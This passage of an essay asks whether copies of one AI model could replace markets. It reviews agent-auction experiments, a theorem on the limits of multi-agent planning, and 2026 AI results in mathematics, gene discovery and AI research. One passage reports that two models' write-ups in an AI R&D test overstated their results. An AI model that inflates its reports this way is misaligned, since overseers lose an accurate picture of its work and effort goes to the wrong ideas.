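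However, only a prompt goes bankrupt, and the same weights that wrote it write its replacement. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that no AI technology can recreate the entrepreneurs who drive a market. Economy of Minds cannot settle that, since nobody designed it to try, but it does show that an auction alone does not produce entrepreneurs. The part closest to an entrepreneur is the model that rewrites prompts, and it works mainly from the agents' past successes and failures on tasks that people have chosen. Qi and colleagues name the unchanging model as a main limitation, because some tasks may require abilities that no prompt can supply.

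Opening the market to outsiders, as Miller and Drexler proposed, would change what its prices measure. If real customers paid the final reward in place of a fixed score, an agent that designed a lighter fire blanket could grow rich even though nobody had specified that weight mattered. Its payments would also enrich whichever agent's earlier work it had built on.

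## A manager model tested against a market of models

*Economy of Minds* compared its market with single agents and debating groups, but not with a manager that hands out the work. The blogger Rohit Krishnan has since made that comparison in *Why Coase needs Hayek* (2026). He starts from Coase's theory of the firm, which suggests that companies will split into smaller units as negotiating becomes cheaper. Those units would still have to coordinate, either by planning or through markets.

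### Fifteen tasks

Krishnan wrote five tasks in coding, five in reasoning and five in synthesis, which involved framing a problem and weighing trade-offs. He tried three arrangements:

- Alone: one strong model did the whole task.
- Manager: a strong model split the task into parts, sent them to three workers, collected the answers, looked for flaws and revised the result.
- Market: three models bid for the task. The system picked a winner, judged its answer and updated its reputation for later tasks. If the answer was bad, another model could try.

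| Arrangement | Mean score, all tasks (out of 10) | Mean score, reasoning | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 7.2 | 5.1 | $1.69 |
| Manager | 6.7 | 5.2 | $5.33 |
| Market | 7.2 | 7.1 | $1.34 |

The manager cost four times as much as the market and scored half a point lower. The market only matched the score of the model working alone, but cost about a fifth less.

The market did well only because of the reasoning tasks. The averages imply that on coding and synthesis together, the model working alone was about a point ahead of the market, and the market had no clear lead over the manager. Much of the market's lead in reasoning came from one probability problem, whose correct answer, 10/33, appeared only in the market's runs. If a right answer scored 10 and a wrong one 0, solving this problem every time would add 2 points to the market's reasoning average, which is its whole lead. It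 would also add 0.7 points to the overall average, more than the market's lead over the manager, so the headline result may depend on this one question.

In coding, the model working alone won two of the five tasks and tied on another. Krishnan thinks this is because good code needs one mind to keep the whole design in view. The manager won on a task that divided easily into parts. The market gave 9 of its 15 coding runs to GPT-5.2, and in 4 runs no model took the job. An unclaimed job costs very little, so some of the market's saving may come from jobs that were never done.

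### The judge and the retries

Several readers of Krishnan's essay objected that the comparison was unfair. One pointed out that only the market had a judge and a retry loop in the essay's diagram. Another argued that the bidding did nothing, and that a perfect judge with enough attempts could solve almost anything. Krishnan replied that the judge was far from perfect.

The published design supports the objection. The manager could criticise and revise its own answer, but the essay does not describe anyone rejecting that answer and giving the whole task to a different model. It describes no check for the model working alone. Krishnan's own explanation also has little to do with prices. He attributes the market's success at reasoning to independent attempts, failure detection and retries, and says the models were bad at bidding.

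Retries can produce a gain similar in size to the market's lead on reasoning without any bidding, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model solves half of a set of problems, and a judge rejects four out of five wrong answers and no right ones. If a different model, equally good but with unrelated weaknesses, then tries the rejected problems, the success rate rises from 50 to 70 per cent. If a copy of the first model tries them instead, and can solve only a fifth of the problems the first copy missed, the rate rises to just 58 per cent. A unified AI population would be closer to the second case, because its copies share blind spots.

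### A limit on what delegation can do

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a theorem that helps to explain why a judge can matter more than the number of agents. They treat a team of agents as a network that passes messages forward and ends in one decision. Let Y be the right answer, A the network's answer, and S all the signals that enter from outside, such as the user's request, documents and the results of tests. A loss function, ℓ(A, Y), measures how bad the answer is. For any bounded loss function,

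average of ℓ(A, Y) ≥ V(S),

where V(S) is the lowest average loss that anyone could achieve by making the best possible use of S.

The proof is that the agents' messages depend only on S and random choices, so they add no information about Y for someone who already knows S. A central decision-maker who had S could imitate the entire network, and might do better. Splitting the work among planners, workers and critics therefore cannot beat that decision-maker, and it can do worse if the messages leave out something important.

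A new signal from outside, such as the result of running a piece of code, can lower the limit. A critic that only rereads the team's answer adds no such signal. Ao and colleagues illustrated both points with GPT-4.1 mini. On 200 multiple-choice questions with four options, the model scored 90.7 per cent by itself. A chain of three agents scored 43.5 per cent, and a chain of five scored 22.5 per cent, which is no better than guessing. A three-agent chain that passed on probabilities scored 75.2 per cent. On questions about invented facts, a lookup tool raised the score from 24.3 to 82.7 per cent.

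They also warn that comparing ways of organising agents cannot isolate the effect of the organisation if one side has more information. This applies to Krishnan's test if the judge could run code or see an answer key, because the market then had evidence that the other arrangements lacked.

However, the theorem is about an ideal decision-maker who instantly draws every correct conclusion from the evidence. A mathematical problem usually contains all the information needed to solve it, so this decision-maker would have nothing to discover. Real models have to search for the solution, and ten copies may find a proof that one copy misses. The theorem therefore does not show that a real manager model should beat a real market.

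### What the Austrians would reject

Hayek could have accepted the theorem, since he granted that a market does worse than a single mind with all the knowledge anyone has or could acquire. Austrian economists reject the assumptions that would make the theorem a case for planning.

In the comparison, the centre gets the same information as the network. Hayek and Lavoie thought human beings could not achieve this, though AI copies come closer to doing so.

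The theorem also takes the outside signals as given. In the Austrian account, rivalry creates many of them, such as the price of the heat-resistant fibre or the news that a roofing firm has failed. A planner who saw all these signals might use them better than the market does, but they would not exist without the rivals.

Finally, the decision-maker already knows which answers are possible and how bad each mistake would be. Kirzner's planner may not know that a possibility exists, in which case the planner cannot give it a probability. Measuring mistakes with a single loss function also requires a single ranking of ends, which for Hayek distinguishes an organisation from a market.

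### What a bid could add

Prices might still be useful when the answers and their value are known, because a bid can convey what an agent knows about its own abilities. A month before Krishnan's essay, *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) set out a simple model of this with one cheap agent and one expensive one. Each agent knows in advance whether it can do a particular task, but the customer does not.

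Suppose a task is worth 10 credits. The cheap agent costs 1 credit to run and can do 60 per cent of tasks, while the expensive one costs 4 and can do 80 per cent. Whether one agent can do a task is independent of whether the other can.

| Rule | Tasks completed | Average cost | Average net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the expensive agent | 80% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Use both at once | 92% | 5.0 | 4.2 |
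| Always use the cheap agent | 60% | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Try the cheap agent, then the expensive one if a judge finds a failure | 92% | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| Market in which each agent bids only if it can do the task | 92% | 1.9 | 7.3 |

Fradkin and Krishnan prove that the market is at least as good as using either agent alone or both at once. They do not consider the retry rule, which in this example achieves more than two-thirds of the market's advantage over the cheap agent. Bidding adds the remaining 0.7 credits by avoiding attempts that would fail, and it would add more if failures became known too late for a retry.

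### Models that misjudge their own abilities

This benefit disappears if agents do not know what they can do. To test whether models know this, Fradkin and Krishnan gave six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 93 real software repairs that automatic tests could check. Before each repair, each model estimated its chance of success and how many tokens it would use.

The six models solved between 75 and 81 per cent of the tasks, but their average estimates of their chance of success ranged from 61 to 93 per cent. Only the two Claude models made better forecasts than using the average success rate for every task. Gemini 3 Pro Preview estimated that it would use about 1,800 tokens per task but used about 56,000.

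Fradkin and Krishnan then converted each estimate into a bid at which the model would expect to break even:

bid = (token cost + $2 × (1 − p)) / p,

where p is the model's stated chance of success and $2 is the penalty for failure. A model won a task if its bid was below a limit drawn at random between $0 and $1. Gemini and GPT-5.2 both solved 80.6 per cent of the tasks, so apart from token costs, both should have bid about 48 cents on average. But Gemini's average estimate of 92.9 per cent implies a bid of 15 cents, and GPT-5.2's estimate of 63.2 per cent implies $1.16, which could never win. In the simulation, Gemini won 84.6 per cent of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4 per cent. The auction treated a difference in confidence as a difference in ability.

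Telling the models about their past results corrected their average estimates but did not raise their profits. The reason, according to Krishnan and Fradkin in *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, is that a bidder's estimates can be right on average without identifying which tasks suit it.

Fradkin and Krishnan also ran a live market on 50 of the tasks. This test was fairer than Krishnan's later one, because GPT-5.2 working alone also got a second attempt. The market solved 29 tasks and GPT-5.2 solved 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A manager model that assigned the tasks to the same six models solved 27, while a repeat of the market solved 23. The market's score changed by six tasks between two runs of the same set-up, so the manager's lead of four means little. There is no sign in these results that bidding helped, and Fradkin and Krishnan attribute most of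 the original gain to having different models available.

Copies of one model can bet sensibly when they do not have to judge their own abilities. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) had three copies of Claude Opus 4.8 bet on a hidden fact. One had a perfect sensor, while the others' sensors were wrong 10 and 25 per cent of the time. After 40 rounds, the copy with the perfect sensor had at least 99.9 per cent of the money in all five runs. A manager who knew the error rates could have asked that copy without running a market. In another market, two copies with identical information ended up with different amounts of money, so wealth did not always reflect knowledge.

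### Traders that wait too long

In an ordinary market, agents also have to agree on prices. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith, with copies of one model in place of people. Eleven buyers each had a private maximum price and eleven sellers each had a private minimum, all between $0.75 and $3.25. Supply and demand balanced at $2.00, with six trades per round, but no trader knew this. Smith's traders moved close to that price within five rounds.

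| Traders | Price spread, round 1 | Price spread, round 5 | Trades, round 5 | Share of possible gains, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith) | 11.8% | 3.5% | 6 | Not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 6.2 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 3.5 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 4.1 | 72% |

The price spread measures how far trades were from $2.00, as a percentage of that price. Only the smallest model followed the human pattern of steady improvement. Copies of GPT-5.4 kept improving their offers one cent at a time, and the round often ended before buyers and sellers agreed on a price. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that more time might have produced more trades. They had told the agents to maximise profit without saying how to weigh a better price against the risk of no trade.

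A unified population could avoid this problem. If its copies reported their limits honestly, a program could sort the 22 numbers and find the $2.00 price at once. The agents in this experiment had a reason to withhold their limits from each other because they had separate interests.

AI agents may do better under rules that leave less room for bargaining. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) concludes that rules for pairing participants work more as their designers intended with AI agents than with people. It also suggests that markets for AI agents may need stricter guarantees that nobody can gain by giving false information.

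### Agents that learn to bid

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) dealt with poor self-knowledge by training the bidders. As in Economy of Minds, each agent buys the unfinished work from the one before, but here a small network attached to each agent uses the agent's profits and losses to learn how much to bid, while the language model stays unchanged.

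In a simulated chain of translations, this market collapsed when only one agent could do each step. The sole buyer offered almost nothing, so the agents before it could not cover their costs and went bankrupt. With several competitors at each step, bids rose and the market settled on a route from French to English through Spanish that cost 2 cents, compared with 50 cents for direct translation.

Exact copies cause a different problem. If the winner pays the runner-up's bid and both bid the same, the winner makes no profit, so an independent owner has no reason to take part. This helps a unified population, whose copies can work without profit, because identical bids pass the full value of the work back to the agent that did the previous step. An earlier proof that such auctions can lead to the best overall plan relied on exact copies for this reason.

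The main test was a market for answering questions. Eight agents searched four separate collections of documents, and a ninth wrote the answer. All nine used the same small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

| Method | Correct answers | Cost per task (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, small model | 48.4% | 0.035 |
| Market, less successful training method | 40.0% | 0.053 |
| Market, best training method | 73.4% | 0.102 |
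| Single agent, larger model | 78.8% | 1.060 |

The better market nearly matched the larger model at a tenth of the cost. But a central model had rated each agent's relevance to the task from 0 to 10, and the agents based their bids on these ratings. The bidders had also learned from many earlier questions, while the single agents relied on prompts. A fair comparison would train a central manager on the same ratings and rewards. On another set of questions, the market scored 85.0 per cent and a single agent with the same model scored 84.8, but the market cost eight times as much.

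The mathematics test compared an auction with a manager more directly. Agents bid to check or improve a solution, and another agent bid to submit it as it stood. The auction solved 74.8 per cent of the problems with an average of 0.28 revisions. A prompted manager solved 72.6 per cent with an average of 0.24 revisions, and a rule of always making two revisions solved 71.8 per cent.

### What prices added

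Krishnan's experiment cannot show what prices added, because it included no arrangement without prices that had the same judge and retries. MarketBench included such an arrangement, and bidding brought no measurable gain over a manager with the same models. In Struski and colleagues' market, honest reports would have revealed anything that prices did. In Qian's market, prices moved money to the best-informed copy, but only because the experimenter had given the copies different information.

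The mathematics auction is the best evidence that prices can achieve more than variety and retries. It beat a fixed number of retries because the bids helped determine when another attempt was worthwhile. But its lead over the manager was only 2.2 points, and Gemp and colleagues trained the bidders but not the manager. Payments between agents may still be a good way to learn what each step is worth, and a single owner could use them without giving the copies separate aims. If the copies bid what the work was worth instead of seeking a profit, a lone buyer would have no reason to underpay, and the translation chain need not collapse.

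## AI systems working on open research problems

Most of the market experiments gave agents questions whose answers somebody already knew. Answers to such questions are easy to score, but they cannot show whether copies of one model would find something new to everyone. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had their models work on questions that nobody had publicly answered. The results in mathematics are strong evidence against the view that all discovery needs a market, but the evidence from other fields is more mixed.

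### The local smoothing proof

If ripples start all round the edge of a circular pond, they meet in the middle and briefly form a tall spike. In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed the *local smoothing conjecture*, which is roughly that such extreme focusing never lasts long, so a wave is much less concentrated at a typical moment than at its worst moment. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. On 18 October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the conjecture in every dimension. According to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), the key was a new auxiliary differential equation that the model constructed for the proof.

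Two other famous conjectures follow from this one. The first, the Kakeya conjecture, is about shapes that contain a needle pointing in every direction. According to the conjecture, such a shape must have as many dimensions as the space around it, even though it can have zero volume. Wang and Joshua Zahl had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. The second is Stein's restriction conjecture, a central problem about how waves combine.

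This was discovery in the full sense, since nobody had a proof and the central equation was new. No prices guided the work, and no instance had property to lose. But mathematicians had already done an important part of the work by choosing the question and showing, through 35 years of research on it and related questions, that an answer would matter.

OpenAI had a version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean a day later, and released both versions on 26 October. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to work out what the results mean.

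### How OpenAI ran its attempts

The most useful information about OpenAI's methods concerns an earlier batch of results, released on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) collects the main figures.

| The October batch | Number or share |
|---|---|
| Open problems given to the model | About 4,000 |
| Problems with a result | 372 |
| Fully solved | 63% of the 372 |
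| Solved only in special cases | 27% of the 372 |
| Complete proof in Lean | 42% of the 372 |
| Answered by a counterexample | 21% of the 372 |
| Proofs withdrawn by 10 October | 3 |
| Proofs that needed repairs | 14 |

OpenAI told reporters little about how the work was organised, but it did disclose that almost every result came from one agent answering one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) and Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues convert this very roughly into 1 million to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. They point out that this budget rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents used before.

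These instances did not bid against one another, debate or divide up a problem. The variety came partly from the list of problems and perhaps partly from within each attempt. A million tokens, about the length of several novels, is enough for an instance to try many approaches in turn. The instance can also see what it has already tried, as GPT-4o could when it listed product ideas in one session.

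Running many instances helps a great deal with this kind of work. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, the 4,000 problems would have needed 12,000 hours of computing. One instance would take more than 16 months, and 4,000 instances would take three hours. At Leech and colleagues' prices, the work would cost between $400,000 and $4 million. But running 4,000 more instances on the same problems would probably add fewer results than the first 4,000 did, because the copies share blind spots.

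Some results also built on others. For example, a proof that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the same batch. A population that shares its findings quickly can evidently use one discovery to make another without waiting for journal publication.

Harder problems seem to need more organisation. The batch's best-known result narrowed the region where the zeta function, which governs the spacing of prime numbers, can equal zero. OpenAI said this proof did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took much more computing. Scientific American describes another prompt that told a model to delegate work to as many as 64 agents in parallel. Agents that communicate can catch one another's false proofs and invented references. The prompt also told the model not to dismiss the problem just because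 it was unsolved, and to spend at least eight hours on it before giving up.

A model given accounts of decades of failed attempts has good reason to predict that it will fail too. Here the prompters got it to persist by writing a few sentences, so a unified AI population may not need overconfident entrepreneurs to keep working on unlikely ideas. It still needs a way to choose which unlikely idea to work on, and in these cases the prompt specified the idea.

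The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that OpenAI had left out most of what a scientist would want to know. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), he complained that outsiders could not tell how the company had trained the model, or whether the model wrote each proof in one attempt or revised it after checks in Lean. He also listed the failure rate as unknown, although OpenAI's release did include the number of problems attempted. The complaint about training is more serious. AlphaStar's agents improved by competing with one another during training, and OpenAI's model may have done something similar. An agent that works alone on a proof could therefore still owe its skill to competition during training.

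### What a proof checker replaces

A proof in Lean has to spell out every step. A small program checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any does not. Nothing the author says outside the proof affects the result, and the check is the same whether the author is a professor or one of many copies of a model.

Suppose 1,000 instances each have an independent 0.5 per cent chance of finding a correct proof. There is a 99 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. On average, five will succeed and 995 will write something wrong. If further copies of the model judge the proofs and approve 5 per cent of the wrong ones, about 50 wrong proofs will pass alongside the five right ones. More judges will not help much if they all miss the same mistakes. If Lean checks the proofs instead, only correct ones will pass, and the population needs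 only one of them.

A market tests ideas slowly and at great expense, by letting firms fail. A checker rejects a bad proof before anyone relies on it, and the failed attempt uses only computing. The population can therefore keep working even if 999 of every 1,000 attempts fail, which few firms could do. It also avoids the blanket firm's mistake of relying on agreement among its copies.

The checker tests only the statement it receives. People still have to check that the formal statement means what it should, as *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. For the zeta function this was fairly easy, because the statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. Papers can also include results beyond the checked theorem. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture with a space that has the topology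 of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (GeekRadar, 2026) explains that Lean accepted the proof for one such space, but the papers describe infinitely many.

Lean also cannot show which theorems are worth proving or which proofs are worth reading. The October batch included a proof that certain possible exceptions to the expected behaviour of prime numbers, called Landau–Siegel zeros, do not exist. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, mathematicians then began competing to find the simplest version. Ben Green of Oxford found an elegant one in conversation with OpenAI's Astra model, and others refined it with Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, tried to use more elementary methods, which shortened the proof to three pages.

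Lean would have accepted either the long proof or the short one. The mathematicians wanted more than validity from a proof, and disagreed a little about what. A unified AI population could instruct its copies to prefer short proofs, but someone would first have to think that shortness, elementary methods, or a clear explanation of why the theorem is true was worth having.

### A search of DNA databases by 950 agents

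Biology has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. The agents ran for about 20,000 hours in total, roughly ten years of full-time work for one person. By early October nobody knew what the system did.

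Others may have made this discovery first. CNN (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, complained that the announcement was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. The New York Times (2026), in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reported Anthropic's reply that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

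If the Copenhagen team found the system first, the agents did not discover it in the strict sense, because somebody already knew about it. The agents' search would still be good evidence of what they can do, because an unpublished finding naturally creates the kind of test with hidden facts that Hayek dismissed too quickly. The Copenhagen team's knowledge would also make no difference to a population cut off from human science.

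Mestre's suspicion that people guided the agents matters more. If a database contains a million families of genes and a biologist suggests a feature that only 1,000 of them share, the agents have a thousandth of the search left to do. They might do it faster than any human team, but the biologist would have supplied the hunch, and the Austrians think a planner cannot order hunches. Without a full record of the instructions, outsiders cannot tell how much of the search the agents planned.

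Finding the genes was also only the first step. Researchers noticed CRISPR's repeated stretches of DNA in 1987, but it took until 2012 for a team to show that one of its enzymes could cut DNA at places they chose. A database search can suggest that a group of genes belongs together, but laboratory work is needed to show what the enzymes do. OpenAI's biological work has the same limit. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) describes thousands of agents that analysed data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. The agents produced possible mechanisms for scientists to test, which will take much longer than the analysis did.

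### Inventing a better way to train AI

A population of AI copies would benefit greatly if it could improve its own training. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent one that people had invented. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent.

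Neither model had seen the human method, so this too was close to a test with a hidden fact. The models could check their ideas, and they ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to do so. Evidently, a good test is not enough when none of the ideas being tested is good. But these experiments also cost much more than a check in Lean, so the models could not try thousands of ideas and keep the one that worked.

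Two newer models already knew about the human method and did better, but still did not fully solve the task, so part of the difficulty must lie in making an idea work, not just in having it. The newer models are also more capable, and the comparison cannot separate that effect from the effect of knowing the method. The first two models' write-ups also overstated their results, which Epoch AI could correct because it measured the outcome itself. A population that relied on its copies' reports would have thought its research was going better than it was, and might have put more work into the wrong ideas.

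Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a looser task. They chose two research questions whose human authors had not yet published their answers, so the agents could not have read them. The agents did all the engineering and got the experiments running, but the original authors rejected both results. The failure therefore had more to do with research judgement than with programming. The original authors' verdict is valuable because they knew the questions better than almost anyone, though they may have preferred answers like their own.

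These two studies cover only three problems, too few to establish a general weakness. A system that solved 9 per cent of hard problems, as OpenAI's model did with the October list, would fail all three about 75 per cent of the time. The models tested were also older than the one that proved the local smoothing conjecture. The studies are better evidence that success in mathematics does not automatically carry over to research where each test takes time and money and people disagree about what makes a good answer.

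### Broader searches and separate owners

More varied experiments might have helped. *FML-bench* (2025) compared research agents on eight basic problems in machine learning and found that agents that explored a broad range of approaches did better than those that kept refining a few. This fits the results from AlphaEvolve. But the agents also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that breadth caused the better results. The agents' designers produced the breadth by changing how each agent searched, without introducing rivalry.

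To find out what rivals add, researchers would have to vary who owns the agents. In most experiments with groups of research agents, one organisation controls all the agents. The MACC (Multi-Agent Collaborative Competition) proposal would instead let independently owned agents post their work in a shared space. Rewards would encourage them to work openly, produce reproducible results and avoid wasted searches.

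MACC is a design for experiments, so it offers no evidence yet. A useful experiment would compare one owner with a group of ten separate owners, giving each side the same models and the same total computing power. If the ten owners did better, separate ownership would have added something that better organisation had not. They might do no better if they all rented the same model and gave it similar instructions. Ten people who know different things about a problem would probably instruct it differently, but one owner could also hire ten such people, so the experiment would have to give both sides the same knowledge too.

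### Facts about nature and facts about customers

All these projects looked for what Hayek called general facts, which stay true while people check them. For example, whether the local smoothing proof is correct doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

A scientific finding may not show what customers want. Suppose laboratory work shows that new enzymes can make a crop resist drought. AI agents could work out which genes to change and predict the yield, but someone would have to sell the seed to learn whether farmers would pay for it, or whether a rival seed would make it obsolete by the following spring.

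Success in mathematics therefore remains weak evidence that an AI population could run an economy, but mathematics can have practical consequences. In October OpenAI also disproved a long-standing assumption about the minimum time computers need to solve certain logical problems. If someone uses that proof to write faster programs, judging the improvement will not depend on anyone's taste.

### Rivals in the background

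All of these discoveries took place in a world with rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, staff and investors, and that competition drives spending on the models and makes each company eager to announce discoveries first. The models also learned from the writings of scientists and firms that had competed for centuries. Even when a single instance working without rivals proves a theorem from a single prompt in three hours, it relies on a model that earlier rivalry helped produce.

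Rivalry may have influenced the choice of problems too. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down by predicting infinite speeds. The company said it began work on 1 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Levent Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denied this, Scientific American reported. Twenty-four winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected in a letter, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* (2026).

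If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI learned from rivals that a famous problem had become easier to attack, and its model did the rest of the work. Competition in markets and scientific communities produces such news as a by-product. If OpenAI is right, its model didn't need the hint. The two accounts have very different implications for an isolated AI population, but a correct proof is consistent with both.

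Rivals also kept the companies honest about their work. Mestre's complaint led people to ask how far Anthropic had guided its agents, and mathematicians pressed OpenAI to disclose more. In November, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) still criticised the company's lack of transparency. Some of these disputes are about credit, which a unified population would not care about. But outsiders who want to prove a finding wrong also help anyone who might otherwise believe it.

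A cleaner test would be to give one population of AI copies its own laboratories, cut it off from outside news for a year, and compare its findings with those of laboratories that kept competing. The population would still start with a great deal of knowledge that competing researchers had produced. The longer it stayed isolated, the less that knowledge would explain its findings, particularly if it had to choose new problems after finishing the ones people had left it.
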